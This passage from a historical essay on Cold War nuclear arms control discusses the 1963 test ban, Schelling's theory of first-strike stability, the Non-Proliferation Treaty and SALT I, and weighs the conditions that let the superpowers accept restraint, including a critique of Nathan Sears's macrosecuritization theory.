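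On 10 June 1963, at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He still called communism repugnant, but he reminded them that "we all breathe the same air". He announced that talks would begin in Moscow and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. The talks began on 15 July, and the negotiators finished in ten days.

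When Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he directly answered Teller's kind of arithmetic. He admitted that the number of children with cancer might seem small to some people compared with ordinary risks. But fallout came from tests that governments had chosen to conduct. It was not a natural hazard, he said, "and it is not a statistical issue".

Fallout alone cannot explain why Moscow signed in 1963, because the Soviet Union had turned down nearly the same treaty when the West offered it in 1962. By 1963 the missile crisis had taken place, the Soviet Union had finished a large series of tests, its scientists had learned to test underground, and its quarrel with China had become public. Kennedy was also thinking about China, and he instructed his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help prevent a Chinese bomb or accept American action against it. Declassified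 papers in the National Security Archive show that American negotiators were concerned with world opinion, their allies, the Soviet programme and the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty appealed to people who feared the bomb and also to people worried about a particular country getting one.

### The price of the Senate's approval

Kennedy needed the military's support to get the treaty through the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, gave that support on condition that the government adopt four safeguards:

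1. A "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests to improve American weapons.
2. Modern weapons laboratories that would attract and keep good scientists.
3. Facilities kept ready so that the United States could quickly resume tests in the atmosphere.
4. Better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The Joint Chiefs' eight-page statement never mentions fallout. They judged that the United States was ahead overall and that successful Soviet cheating would not matter much. They admitted that the Soviet Union would keep its lead in very large bombs, but they had never much wanted bombs of that size. The treaty's broader advantages persuaded them, especially the chance of "a further division of our enemy", by which they meant a division between Moscow and Peking. They worried most that the treaty would cause "euphoria" in the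 West and make people less willing to pay for defence. Their reasons for accepting the treaty treated the Soviet Union, rather than the bomb, as the threat.

Teller was not satisfied and told senators that the treaty would endanger the country, above all because designers of missile defences needed to know how nuclear explosions in the air affect radar and warheads. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the treaty would deny designers some of this knowledge, but did not think it essential.

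In September Kennedy confirmed the safeguards in a letter to the Senate's two party leaders. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Graham thinks the polls helped by showing senators they would gain nothing from a long fight. Twenty-three senators had regularly opposed Kennedy on related questions, so only about a dozen more could have defeated the treaty. By late October the Atomic Energy Commission was seeking the promised extra money for weapons work that financial year, according to a congressional hearing record.

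Graham also argues that Kennedy might have obtained a complete ban if he had known earlier how popular an agreement with Moscow would be. Some of his advisers later said he regretted not trying harder. But most Americans in the same polls did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word, so they would probably have insisted on inspections, and American public opinion could not have persuaded Khrushchev to accept seven inspections.

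### Testing after the treaty

The numbers of tests below come from standard counts, which vary slightly. They leave out 1963, the year of the treaty.

| | 1953–1962 | 1964–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American tests | 268 | 389 |
| Soviet tests | 218 | 174 |
| Both countries together | 486 | 563 |
| Where they took place | Mostly in the atmosphere | Underground |

The United States and the Soviet Union held more tests in the ten years after the treaty than in the ten years before it, but the earlier period includes the moratorium. If we exclude the months when neither country was testing, the United States held about 37 tests a year before the treaty and 39 a year after it, while the Soviet rate fell from about 30 to 17. So the treaty hardly affected how often the Americans tested, but it may have slowed the Soviets, for whom underground testing was still fairly new.

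The test ban stopped both sides from testing very large bombs at full power and from studying the effects of explosions in the air, and some of their weapon designers badly wanted to do both. But they could still develop new warheads through underground tests, including the small ones that later let a single missile attack several targets. The ban was the first restraint inspired by the weapon framing since 1945 that both governments accepted by treaty, and it placed no limits on their arsenals.

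The treaty worked very well as a measure against fallout. Strontium-90 in milk fell within a few years. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* counts 116 signatories. France and China refused to sign, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980. Higuchi notes that no country that has declared itself a nuclear power since then has tested in the atmosphere.

The treaty also banned underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, but neither side fully complied. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* identifies the Soviet site in Kazakhstan as the worst for leaks. Graham finds many violations but no serious public dispute about them in the United States, where the treaty was too popular for its critics to gain much by complaining.

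Most of the public stopped paying attention once testing moved underground. Higuchi argues that this hid the harm the arms race still did to health and the environment. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984) describes how the movement against nuclear weapons faded after 1963, although the American arsenal kept growing until 1967 and the Soviet one for about twenty years after that.

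## Arms control: limiting the danger while keeping the weapon

While the public paid little attention to the bomb, the American and Soviet governments negotiated about it more successfully than before. By 1972 they had a direct line between their capitals, a treaty to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and limits on their own missiles and missile defences. None required either country to destroy a warhead. The agreements drew heavily on a theory that a small group of strategists worked out between 1958 and 1961. These strategists thought the main danger was that some arsenals gave an advantage to whoever struck first, rather than that the bomb existed.

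### Disarmament and its alternatives

Governments have tried to limit nuclear danger in several ways, which differ in what they leave in place:

| | What it restricts | What happens to existing arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | The number of weapons, perhaps down to none | They shrink or disappear |
| Arms control | Whatever makes war between rivals more likely, more destructive or more costly to prepare for | They may shrink, change or even grow |
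| Non-proliferation | The number of countries that have the weapons | Countries that already have them can keep them |
| The norm against nuclear use | Firing the weapons in a war | They stay, but nobody uses them |

These aims can conflict. For example, Washington did not want West Germany to build a bomb, so it had to convince West Germans that American nuclear weapons would protect them. That was a reason to keep improving the American arsenal.

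The norm against using nuclear weapons is often called the nuclear taboo. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders held back after 1945 partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they came to think that using the bomb was wrong or knew that others thought so. The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling's explanation relied less on morality. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), he predicted that both powers would probably avoid nuclear weapons in a limited war, even though both officially denied that such a war could stay non-nuclear. He thought each would hold back as long as the other did, and that "none at all" was a much easier line to recognize than "only small ones".

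Whichever explanation is right, the norm does not limit arsenals. The American stockpile peaked during the Vietnam War, in which the United States used no nuclear weapons.

### The fear of being second

The new theory grew out of concern that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. In 1956 Albert Wohlstetter's group at RAND, a research institute funded by the Air Force, warned of this danger and recommended getting the bombers into the air within minutes of an alarm. By October 1957 the Air Force was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert.

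Launching bombers on warning of an attack made a surprise attack less likely to succeed, but it also meant that bombers would take off in response to false alarms. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019), a history of Schelling's theory, found that officials on both sides saw the danger almost at once. In April 1958, John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and strike first. The same month, Gromyko described a scenario in which American bombers took off because of a meteor on a radar screen and met Soviet bombers that had taken off in response.

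Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, made this fear the central problem of deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he compared the two powers to gunfighters in a Western. Either can kill the other, so whoever shoots first lives, and a man who doesn't want to shoot may do so because he expects the other to be thinking the same way. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling therefore called a balance stable only when neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back.

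### How vulnerable weapons can start a war

Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, turned this reasoning into a formula in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He later became famous for leaking the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose that peace is worth 0 to a government. Striking first costs it 60, because the victim will hit back with whatever survives, and being struck first costs it 100. Let *q* be the chance, in this government's opinion, that its rival is about to attack. Waiting then costs 100*q* on average, while striking costs 60 for certain. The government does better by striking only if

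100*q* > 60,

which means that *q* must be above 60%. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". With peace worth 0, it is simply the cost of striking first divided by the cost of being struck.

Suppose the rival keeps its bombers on open airfields, where a surprise attack would destroy most of them. Striking first now means a loss of only 20, and the threshold falls to 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. Neither government has become more aggressive, and both still prefer peace to any kind of war. But if a strange radar signal raises the government's estimate to 30%, attacking now has the lower expected loss, whereas the government would have waited if the rival had the safer bombers.

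Schelling wanted to know whether fear could also feed on itself. Suppose that each government sees a 25% chance that the other will attack through madness or accident. If each would strike first only when it saw at least a 60% chance of being attacked, both will wait, and each can work out that the other will wait too. If both thresholds are 20%, both will attack, turning a 25% risk into certain war. Schelling found no outcome between these two as long as both sides calculated and knew each other's situation. A gradual spiral, in which each side's nervousness increases the other's, appeared only when he assumed that people reacted to fear without calculating.

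A country trying to strengthen deterrence can accidentally lower its rival's threshold for striking first. Ellsberg gave the example of slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviets could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so Moscow's loss from striking first would stay at about 60. But the missiles would do great damage if the United States struck first, and might raise Moscow's loss in that case from 100 to 150. The Soviet threshold would then fall from 60% to 60 ÷ 150, or 40%. The United States was installing such missiles in Italy when Ellsberg wrote, and soon put more in Turkey, which Kennedy secretly agreed to remove in 1962.

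Real leaders seem to have been more reluctant to attack than the formula implies. Kennedy later put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, well above the lower threshold in the example. The comparison is loose, because he was estimating the chance of any war, not of a Soviet surprise attack. But the United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons during the crisis, and Kennedy did not attack. The formula is more convincing as a way to compare weapons than as a prediction of what presidents do.

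### Why more missiles could be safer

If the problem is the reward for striking first, fewer weapons are not always better. Schelling imagined a country that needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack so that it can retaliate. Each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target, so firing one at every target leaves half the country's missiles on average, firing two leaves a quarter, and firing three leaves an eighth.

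| Missiles allowed on each side | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over half | Just over 200 |
| 400 | Over three quarters | Over 800 |
| 800 | Over seven eighths | Over 2,400 |

If a treaty allows each side 200 missiles, an attacker who hides a few extra can disarm the other side, but if it allows 800, the attacker has to hide 1,600 to do the same. An abolitionist would correctly reply that 800 missiles on each side would also kill far more people if deterrence failed.

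The strategists' other conclusions were just as strange to anyone used to the language of disarmament. They considered a weapon that could destroy only cities fairly safe, because it gave its owner no reason to shoot first, but thought an accurate missile that could destroy other missiles was dangerous. Schelling admitted that arms control of this kind aimed at "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people". He also insisted that it required no trust, because two governments that hated each other could both want to avoid a war that started by mistake. He thought they would reach a real understanding more easily if they admitted their distrust.

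In 1960 Schelling hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union might limit the danger without a treaty. Each government would hold back and make clear that it would continue to do so only if the other did the same. He pointed to the moratorium on nuclear testing and to unwritten rules about how close bombers flew to the other side's territory. The moratorium collapsed the following year.

Schelling and Morton Halperin, a political scientist at Harvard, set out the theory in a short book, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they presented arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. They argued that rivals shared an interest in avoiding a war neither wanted, spending less on preparing for one and limiting the violence if it came. A general could accept this argument without changing his mind about the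 Soviet Union.

### Bull's different route

Hedley Bull, an Australian at the London School of Economics, supported many of the same policies in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961). He had worked briefly for Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who won the 1959 Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign for disarmament, and had come to think the campaign hopeless. Bull thought that political quarrels caused wars and that governments would not disarm while the quarrels lasted, but that they might accept narrow limits that suited both sides.

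Bull wanted nuclear weapons to stay horrible and in the background. He thought war would become more likely if it became less frightful, so he opposed missile defences and small battlefield nuclear weapons. He also wanted both alliances to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which Western governments refused to do.

Schelling gave weapons a much larger part in causing war than Bull did. He wrote that the two countries were "trapped by our military technology", which had shortened the time for decisions and increased the advantage of going first. This is close to the weapon framing, since the danger comes from the machines and would exist even if both governments were cautious. Bull's position is closer to the rival framing, though he did not put all the blame on one rival.

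### Was instability a discovery?

Wilson argues that the idea of stability came from economics, not from the logic of deterrence, as strategists usually suggest. Schelling trained in the 1940s as an economist who modelled national income, and Wilson shows that he analysed the nervous interaction of two armed powers with the methods he had used to ask whether an economy would settle down after a shock. Schelling knew very little about protecting a bomber force. Wohlstetter and others then attached his idea to weapons-basing plans they had drawn up years earlier.

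The origin of an idea does not make it wrong, and bombers on open airfields were a tempting target whatever Schelling had studied. But Wilson's history is a good reason to be careful with the word "stabilizing". An official who wanted a new submarine could call it stabilizing because it was hard to find, while an opponent could point out that it might approach the coast undetected and attack without warning. Schelling gave this example himself, and he warned that experts would disagree about most weapons and that new technology could quickly overturn their conclusions.

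### The hotline and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. It limited no weapons. In Ellsberg's terms, it did not change the thresholds, but it gave each government a way to lower the other's estimate of the probability of an attack.

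The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft from its Mediterranean fleet to help. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was entering the war.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, a danger that the two powers could not remove by reassuring each other. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon build bombs. Four of them eventually did: China, India, Israel and South Africa. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes how the Chinese test of 1964 alarmed Washington by showing that a country the CIA considered barely able to feed itself could build the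 weapon. Washington worried that a nuclear war between small countries might draw in the superpowers, and that small countries with bombs would be harder to push around. Moscow had similar worries, above all about West Germany.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defined a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised never to acquire the bomb and to accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material. In Article VI, every member promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the article set no numerical targets or deadline.

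Historians usually describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which other countries gave up the bomb in return for nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Cameron cites research suggesting that neither was much of an incentive. The United States did not reserve its technical help for treaty members, and the countries without bombs accepted the vague Article VI because they wanted the treaty's protection from one another more than they wanted disarmament. Article VI did give them grounds for complaint at later conferences.

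India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France and China stayed out until 1992. North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. Sweden, for example, gave up a serious weapons programme. American and Soviet leaders gave up little by comparison, because they did not want to share the bomb widely and saw it as a threat mainly when other countries had it.

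### The limits of 1972

Missile defence was the best test of whether governments accepted the new theory, because protecting cities sounds obviously good. In the worked example, missile defence can be as dangerous as leaving bombers in the open. It would probably fail against a full-scale attack, so the loss from being struck is still 100. But it might stop the few missiles that a victim had left after a surprise attack, and so reduce the loss for the side that strikes first from 60 to 20.

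McNamara made this kind of argument to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin angrily rejected it, saying that defence was moral and offence immoral. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned either country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The two agreements together are usually called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

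| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Defensive missiles | 200 | 200 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656, or 710 in exchange for older launchers | 740, or 950 in exchange for older launchers |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

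Cameron gives the American total for land-based launchers as 1,056, but the force consisted of 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan missiles, which makes 1,054. In 1974 the two governments reduced the number of missile defence sites each was allowed to one. The Americans completed theirs, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months.

The last row of the table shows the largest gap. The United States had begun putting several warheads on one missile and aiming each at a different target. These warheads are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). In Schelling's arithmetic, with 800 missiles on each side and one warhead per missile, an attacker was 1,600 short of the 2,400 it needed. With three warheads on each missile, it has all 2,400 without adding a missile or breaking the treaty. Submarines at sea would still survive, but land-based missiles became tempting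 targets again.

In 1970, each side proposed a ban on MIRVs on terms the other was almost certain to refuse. Washington insisted on inspectors, which raised the old problem that checking an agreement can reveal secrets. Moscow wanted to ban production but allow tests, which would have let it catch up with American technology. The number of warheads on American long-range missiles and bombers roughly doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet number grew even faster.

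### A shared idea or a way to compete?

The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives the strategists much of the credit for the ABM Treaty. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) describes them as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who broadly agree about the causes and remedies of a technical problem and whose advice governments trust. In his account, American experts developed the theory of arms control, their government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union.

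Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, wrote that working on a government study in 1957 had convinced him that nobody could really protect Americans in a nuclear war. American and Soviet scientists had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. According to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), the American scientists argued in 1964 that missile defences would not work against a determined opponent, three years before McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin.

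But Moscow had another reason to sign. American missile defences were technically more advanced, and Soviet negotiators pressed for limits on them while resisting limits on their own growing missile force. The Soviet government may have wanted to stop the race in missile defence because it expected to lose, whether or not it accepted the theory of stability.

Other historians think that Washington was also trying to win. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims for such agreements: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. He argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because people with each aim could support it. Brendan Green and Austin Long found that some American officials in the 1970s still hoped to limit the damage to the United States in a nuclear war by destroying Soviet weapons, and thought that a visible technical lead would impress allies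 and enemies. Green developed the argument in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020).

Nixon's private remarks support the competitive view. He told Congress in 1972 that the agreements would reduce fear for all peoples, but Cameron records that he privately thought only American strength kept the world from "becoming entirely communist". The Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, and after years of war in Vietnam, Congress was unwilling to pay for more American ones. Nixon's missile defence programme had survived in the Senate by one vote in 1969. A treaty could cap the Soviet build-up and shift the competition to technology, where the Americans were ahead. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, insisted on new submarines, missiles and bombers alongside the treaty, much as the Joint Chiefs had demanded safeguards in 1963.

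MIRVs are the best evidence for deciding between these accounts. A government mainly concerned with stability would have tried hard to ban them, and Washington did not. But competition alone does not explain why the ABM Treaty deliberately left both populations exposed, with no time limit, which hardly any politician would have suggested in 1950. The strategists seem to have made that arrangement thinkable, while the negotiators left out what their governments wanted to keep competing over. Schelling himself complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" by counting missiles and neglecting the features that made them dangerous.

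Cameron adds that both governments were trying to preserve a world they dominated. The 1963 test ban made it harder for West Germany to build a bomb, and the 1968 treaty discouraged many other countries from building one. This helps explain why Washington combined arms control with new weapons, since it had to both restrain Moscow and reassure its allies.

### Did governments now see the bomb as the threat?

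Schelling is hard to classify by asking whether he would worry if only the United States had the bomb. In his gunfighter analogy, both sides are armed and each fears shooting second, so an American monopoly would remove that fear. Yet he would have given up an American weapon because it frightened the Soviets, which makes no sense if the Soviet Union is the whole problem. In his theory, the threat comes from two arsenals combined with two suspicious governments.

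Abolitionists do not count this as acceptance of the weapon framing, because arms control made both countries' populations permanent hostages and made that arrangement respectable. It also led some of the abolitionists' natural allies to wait. Adler notes that scientists who favoured disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure, and that the peace movement sometimes helped them.

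The abolitionists' best argument is still that deterrence will fail eventually. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, the chance over a century is about 39%. If arms control cuts the yearly chance in half, the chance over a century is still about 22%.

A strategist would answer that cutting the risk from 39% to 22% is an enormous gain, and that abolition would not eliminate it either. Governments could start making bombs again, as Nitze's group and Russell had both warned, and whichever finished first would face a rival that could not retaliate. Schelling also accused the disarmers of a double standard. If governments were wise enough to disarm completely and never rearm, he argued, they were probably wise enough to keep weapons without using them.

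That reply only partly succeeds. Governments may have only half an hour to respond when deterrence breaks down, but they have months when disarmament does, and the Acheson-Lilienthal group had hoped to give them a year. However, abolition would have required Washington and Moscow to agree on inspections, which they had failed to do in 1946, whereas they could verify the 1972 limits with satellites.

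The ABM Treaty is the strongest evidence that the view of the bomb itself as the threat had gained acceptance by the end of 1972. Both powers gave up the right to build nationwide missile defences that many of their own officers wanted, and the theory behind the treaty treated American as well as Soviet weapons as a source of danger. They gave up less than it seemed, because the Senate might have stopped paying for the American system anyway and the Soviets feared falling behind. The treaty did not last. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* traces the American withdrawal under George W. Bush to plans for a defence against small arsenals such as North Korea's. By then Washington was more worried about who had missiles than about the balance between the American and Russian arsenals.

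## What decided which framing prevailed

Something other than the size of the danger must have affected what the American and Soviet governments would accept. In 1946 they rejected each other's plans for the bomb, and by 1972 they had agreed to leave their own cities undefended against it. Growing danger could explain that change, but it does not explain why, in the summer of 1963, the same two leaders, facing the same arsenals, agreed to ban some nuclear tests but not the rest.

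Writers on the period have suggested six conditions: the balance of power, relations between the two countries, visible harm, warnings from trusted people, a measure each side could check, and a measure that left deterrence in place. The table compares them across the main episodes.

| | 1946: Baruch Plan | 1949–50: hydrogen bomb | 1954–58: test ban proposals | 1963: partial test ban | 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1972: SALT I |
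|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balance of power** | American monopoly | Monopoly just over | Large American lead | Large American lead | Shrinking American lead | Rough parity |
| **Relations** | Getting worse | Hostile | Uneven | Better after the Cuban crisis | Mixed, during the Vietnam War | Relaxed |
| **Visible harm** | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing new | Fallout | Fallout | Nothing new | Nothing new |
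| **Trusted messengers for restraint** | Scientists, some officials | Scientists, in secret | Scientists, divided | Scientists, and the Joint Chiefs on conditions | Officials | Strategists advising the government |
| **Could each side check it?** | Only with free access | Probably, by detecting tests | Disputed | Yes, from abroad | Largely, by inspecting other countries | Yes, by satellite |
| **Compatible with deterrence?** | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
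| **Result** | No agreement | No offer to Moscow | No treaty, but a pause from late 1958 | Treaty | Treaty | Two agreements |

The last row shows whether the two governments accepted a restraint, but not why. In 1963 and 1972 they did so partly for reasons that belong to the rival framing.

### The balance of power and the state of relations

A government with a monopoly has a lot to give up in any agreement, and its rival will not want to sign one that makes the rival's weakness permanent. This fits the failure to reach agreement in 1946, although Zaidi and Dafoe list so many other causes that nobody can say how much the monopoly contributed. Leaders still used the language of the weapon framing while the monopoly lasted. According to the lecture slides of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, said in a joint statement on 15 November 1945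 that there was no defence against nuclear weapons and that saving civilization required international control. The monopoly seems to have mattered later, when Washington had to decide what it would give up and when.

The United States still had about three warheads for every Soviet one in 1968, down from about seven in 1963. But by then the Soviet Union could kill tens of millions of Americans in a war, and that was apparently enough to make both governments want some limits, even without parity. Parity mattered more for the kind of agreement they could reach. The Interim Agreement of 1972 limited the number of missile launchers, and Moscow would hardly have signed limits that left it far behind.

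Good relations were not necessary either. The friendly Geneva summit of 1955 produced no agreement on weapons, while the test ban came nine months after the two countries nearly went to war. On 8 May 1972 Nixon announced that the United States was mining harbours that Soviet ships were using in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later. Each government did need some reason to think that the other wanted the agreement and would go on wanting it, and hardly anyone in Washington believed this of Stalin in 1950.

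Lewis-Jones argues that humanity will be secure only if the great powers first repair their relations and move towards "common security", in which each country treats the other's safety as part of its own. That may be true of abolishing nuclear weapons, but smaller steps, such as the test ban and the hotline, often came first and helped repair relations.

### Visible harm and trusted messengers

Fallout was already harming Americans, which gave campaigners an argument that supporters of the Baruch Plan never had. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) distinguishes a threat, which is close and has a direct causal path to the victim, from a risk, which concerns the conditions for some future harm. In this sense, strontium-90 in milk was much closer to a threat than nuclear war, which remained a risk even for people who thought it likely.

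Visible harm to the public was neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. Nine years passed between the Bravo test and the 1963 treaty, and the agreements of 1968 and 1972 did not follow any new harm. Visible harm had more influence on what governments restrained than on whether they reached an agreement. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that caused most of the fallout but barely limited the design of new warheads.

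International control failed in 1946 even though the scientists who had built the bomb were at the height of their fame and had allies in the Cabinet, so trusted messengers were not enough. They did get the government's attention quickly. National Institute for Public Policy (2025) notes that disarmament ideas first entered official planning in November 1945, before the disarmament movement had much influence with the public. A few well-placed people could put international control on the agenda, but they could not decide its terms. Truman also took only seven minutes to overrule the equally eminent scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission in 1949.

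The position of the armed forces fits the record better. The Joint Chiefs opposed renouncing the hydrogen bomb, and Truman built it. In 1963 and 1972 the Defense Department accepted limits in return for continued testing or new weapons, and both agreements went through. On this evidence, generals were the most useful people to argue for restraint, but they expected something in return.

The one good counterexample is the testing pause of 1958, which grew out of talks that Eisenhower began without first consulting the Defense Department. But a president could order a pause on his own authority, whereas a treaty needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

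### Checking an agreement

The best evidence on how much verification mattered comes from 1963, when Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated over both a complete and a partial test ban. Both bans addressed the same fallout, and the same senators would have voted on either. The complete ban failed over inspections on Soviet territory, which the partial ban did not need. The comparison is imperfect because a complete ban would also have stopped the weapons laboratories from testing underground, and some opponents cared more about that than about inspections.

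The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and let each of its leading members inspect any station there at any time. The Soviet Union, which had no secret factories in Antarctica, accepted these terms while refusing much weaker inspection at home. This suggests that Soviet leaders objected less to inspection itself than to what inspectors might find, as Coe and Vaynman's analysis of transparency and security would predict.

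Governments have also signed agreements they could not verify, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, on which the Soviet Union cheated. Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because he thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, so he lost little by signing. The safer conclusion is that verification was necessary when both governments thought the weapon mattered and each expected the other to want it.

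Being able to verify an agreement was certainly not enough to secure one. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge against the hydrogen bomb relied on much the same verification methods as the 1963 treaty. Neither country yet had the weapon, so neither would have had to give one up. The pledge looked like the most promising opportunity in the table, yet nobody proposed it to Moscow.

### Leaving deterrence in place

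One difference between 1949 and 1963 is that American officials disagreed in 1949 about whether they needed the hydrogen bomb to deter the Soviet Union. The scientific advisers thought they could do without it, the Joint Chiefs thought they needed it, and Truman sided with the Joint Chiefs. The scientists were probably right, but the decision depended on what the people in charge believed about deterrence.

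Of the six conditions, compatibility with deterrence fits the cases most consistently. Between 1946 and 1972, neither great power accepted a restraint that its leaders thought would prevent it from retaliating. The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply would both have ended national nuclear arsenals, and neither government accepted the other's proposal. Both did accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limited the spread of the bomb to other countries, and the ABM Treaty, which made retaliation more certain.

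Military calculation may not be the only reason states keep nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones argues that they also do so for "ontological security", the comfort of a stable identity and familiar relationships. A country that has thought of itself as a nuclear power for decades may find disarmament unsettling even if someone shows it would be safer. This could help explain why Britain and France are attached to their small arsenals. It explains much less about 1946, when the United States had been a nuclear power for less than a year.

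Governments acted on the weapon framing only when they could keep relying on the bomb. This limited what the framing could achieve, since its strongest supporters wanted governments to end that reliance. Verification and compatibility with deterrence therefore look close to necessary for the treaties governments signed. Visible harm, trusted scientists and better relations helped at times. Agreement did not always require parity, though a monopoly was a serious obstacle.

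### Sears's theory

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, made the most ambitious attempt at a general explanation in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. According to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), in *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*, he defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022, though some writers date it to 2023. He died in a fire in March 2023, before he could turn it into a book. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints its abstract, which sets out the argument roughly as follows:

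1. No world government can speak or act for humanity, so the great powers together decide whether a warning on humanity's behalf succeeds.
2. Within each great power, people who want to protect humanity compete with people who want to protect the nation. Their accounts differ over what needs protection, what threatens it and what to do.
3. If the account centred on humanity prevails, the great powers may reach a consensus. If the national account prevails, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common threat.
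4. Three things affect which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence the competing speakers have at home and what they want, and what leaders believe about threats.

Sears examined three cases in detail: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and artificial intelligence since 2014. He looked more briefly at others, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change.

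Most of this fits the nuclear record well. Truman, Stalin and Khrushchev each recognized that the bomb was terrible but still gave priority to the rival. Sears is also right to look at what happened inside each government, where Oppenheimer and Kennan lost to Strauss and Nitze. But leaders' beliefs are very close to what Sears wanted to explain. Saying that a government put the nation first because its leaders feared the rival more than the weapon does little more than restate the result.

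Critics have found a similar problem in his definition of failure. For Sears, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as a threat to humanity's survival and offers a way out, but "fails to catalyze a response by states that is sufficient" to reduce the danger and keep humanity safe. The claim that macrosecuritization failure leaves humanity in danger is therefore true by definition.

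The claim that putting the nation first causes the failure needs evidence. It can also become circular if a historian infers the framing from the outcome. A historian who infers that American leaders put the nation first from the fact that the United States kept its bombs can't then use those priorities to explain why it kept them.

Private records can avoid this problem. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946, in the middle of the talks, so we can identify his priorities from the letter without knowing how the talks ended. For 1946, at least, the evidence for Sears's account does not depend on Sears's definition.

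The treaties of 1963 and 1972 are harder for the theory to explain, because leaders who put the nation first still accepted limits on weapons. A defender of Sears could reply that these treaties count as failures because they were never enough to keep humanity safe. By that standard, almost everything governments did about the bomb after 1945 was a failure, and the theory cannot explain why some of those efforts were so much better than others.

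Even people who admired Sears's work find it difficult to sort the cases into successes and failures. Belfield (2023), a colleague at Cambridge, questions in his tribute *Nathan Sears* whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviets went on to build the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also suggests that controlling missile defences is an excellent example of great-power consensus. If he is right on both counts, one of Sears's successes becomes a failure, and the nuclear record gains a success.

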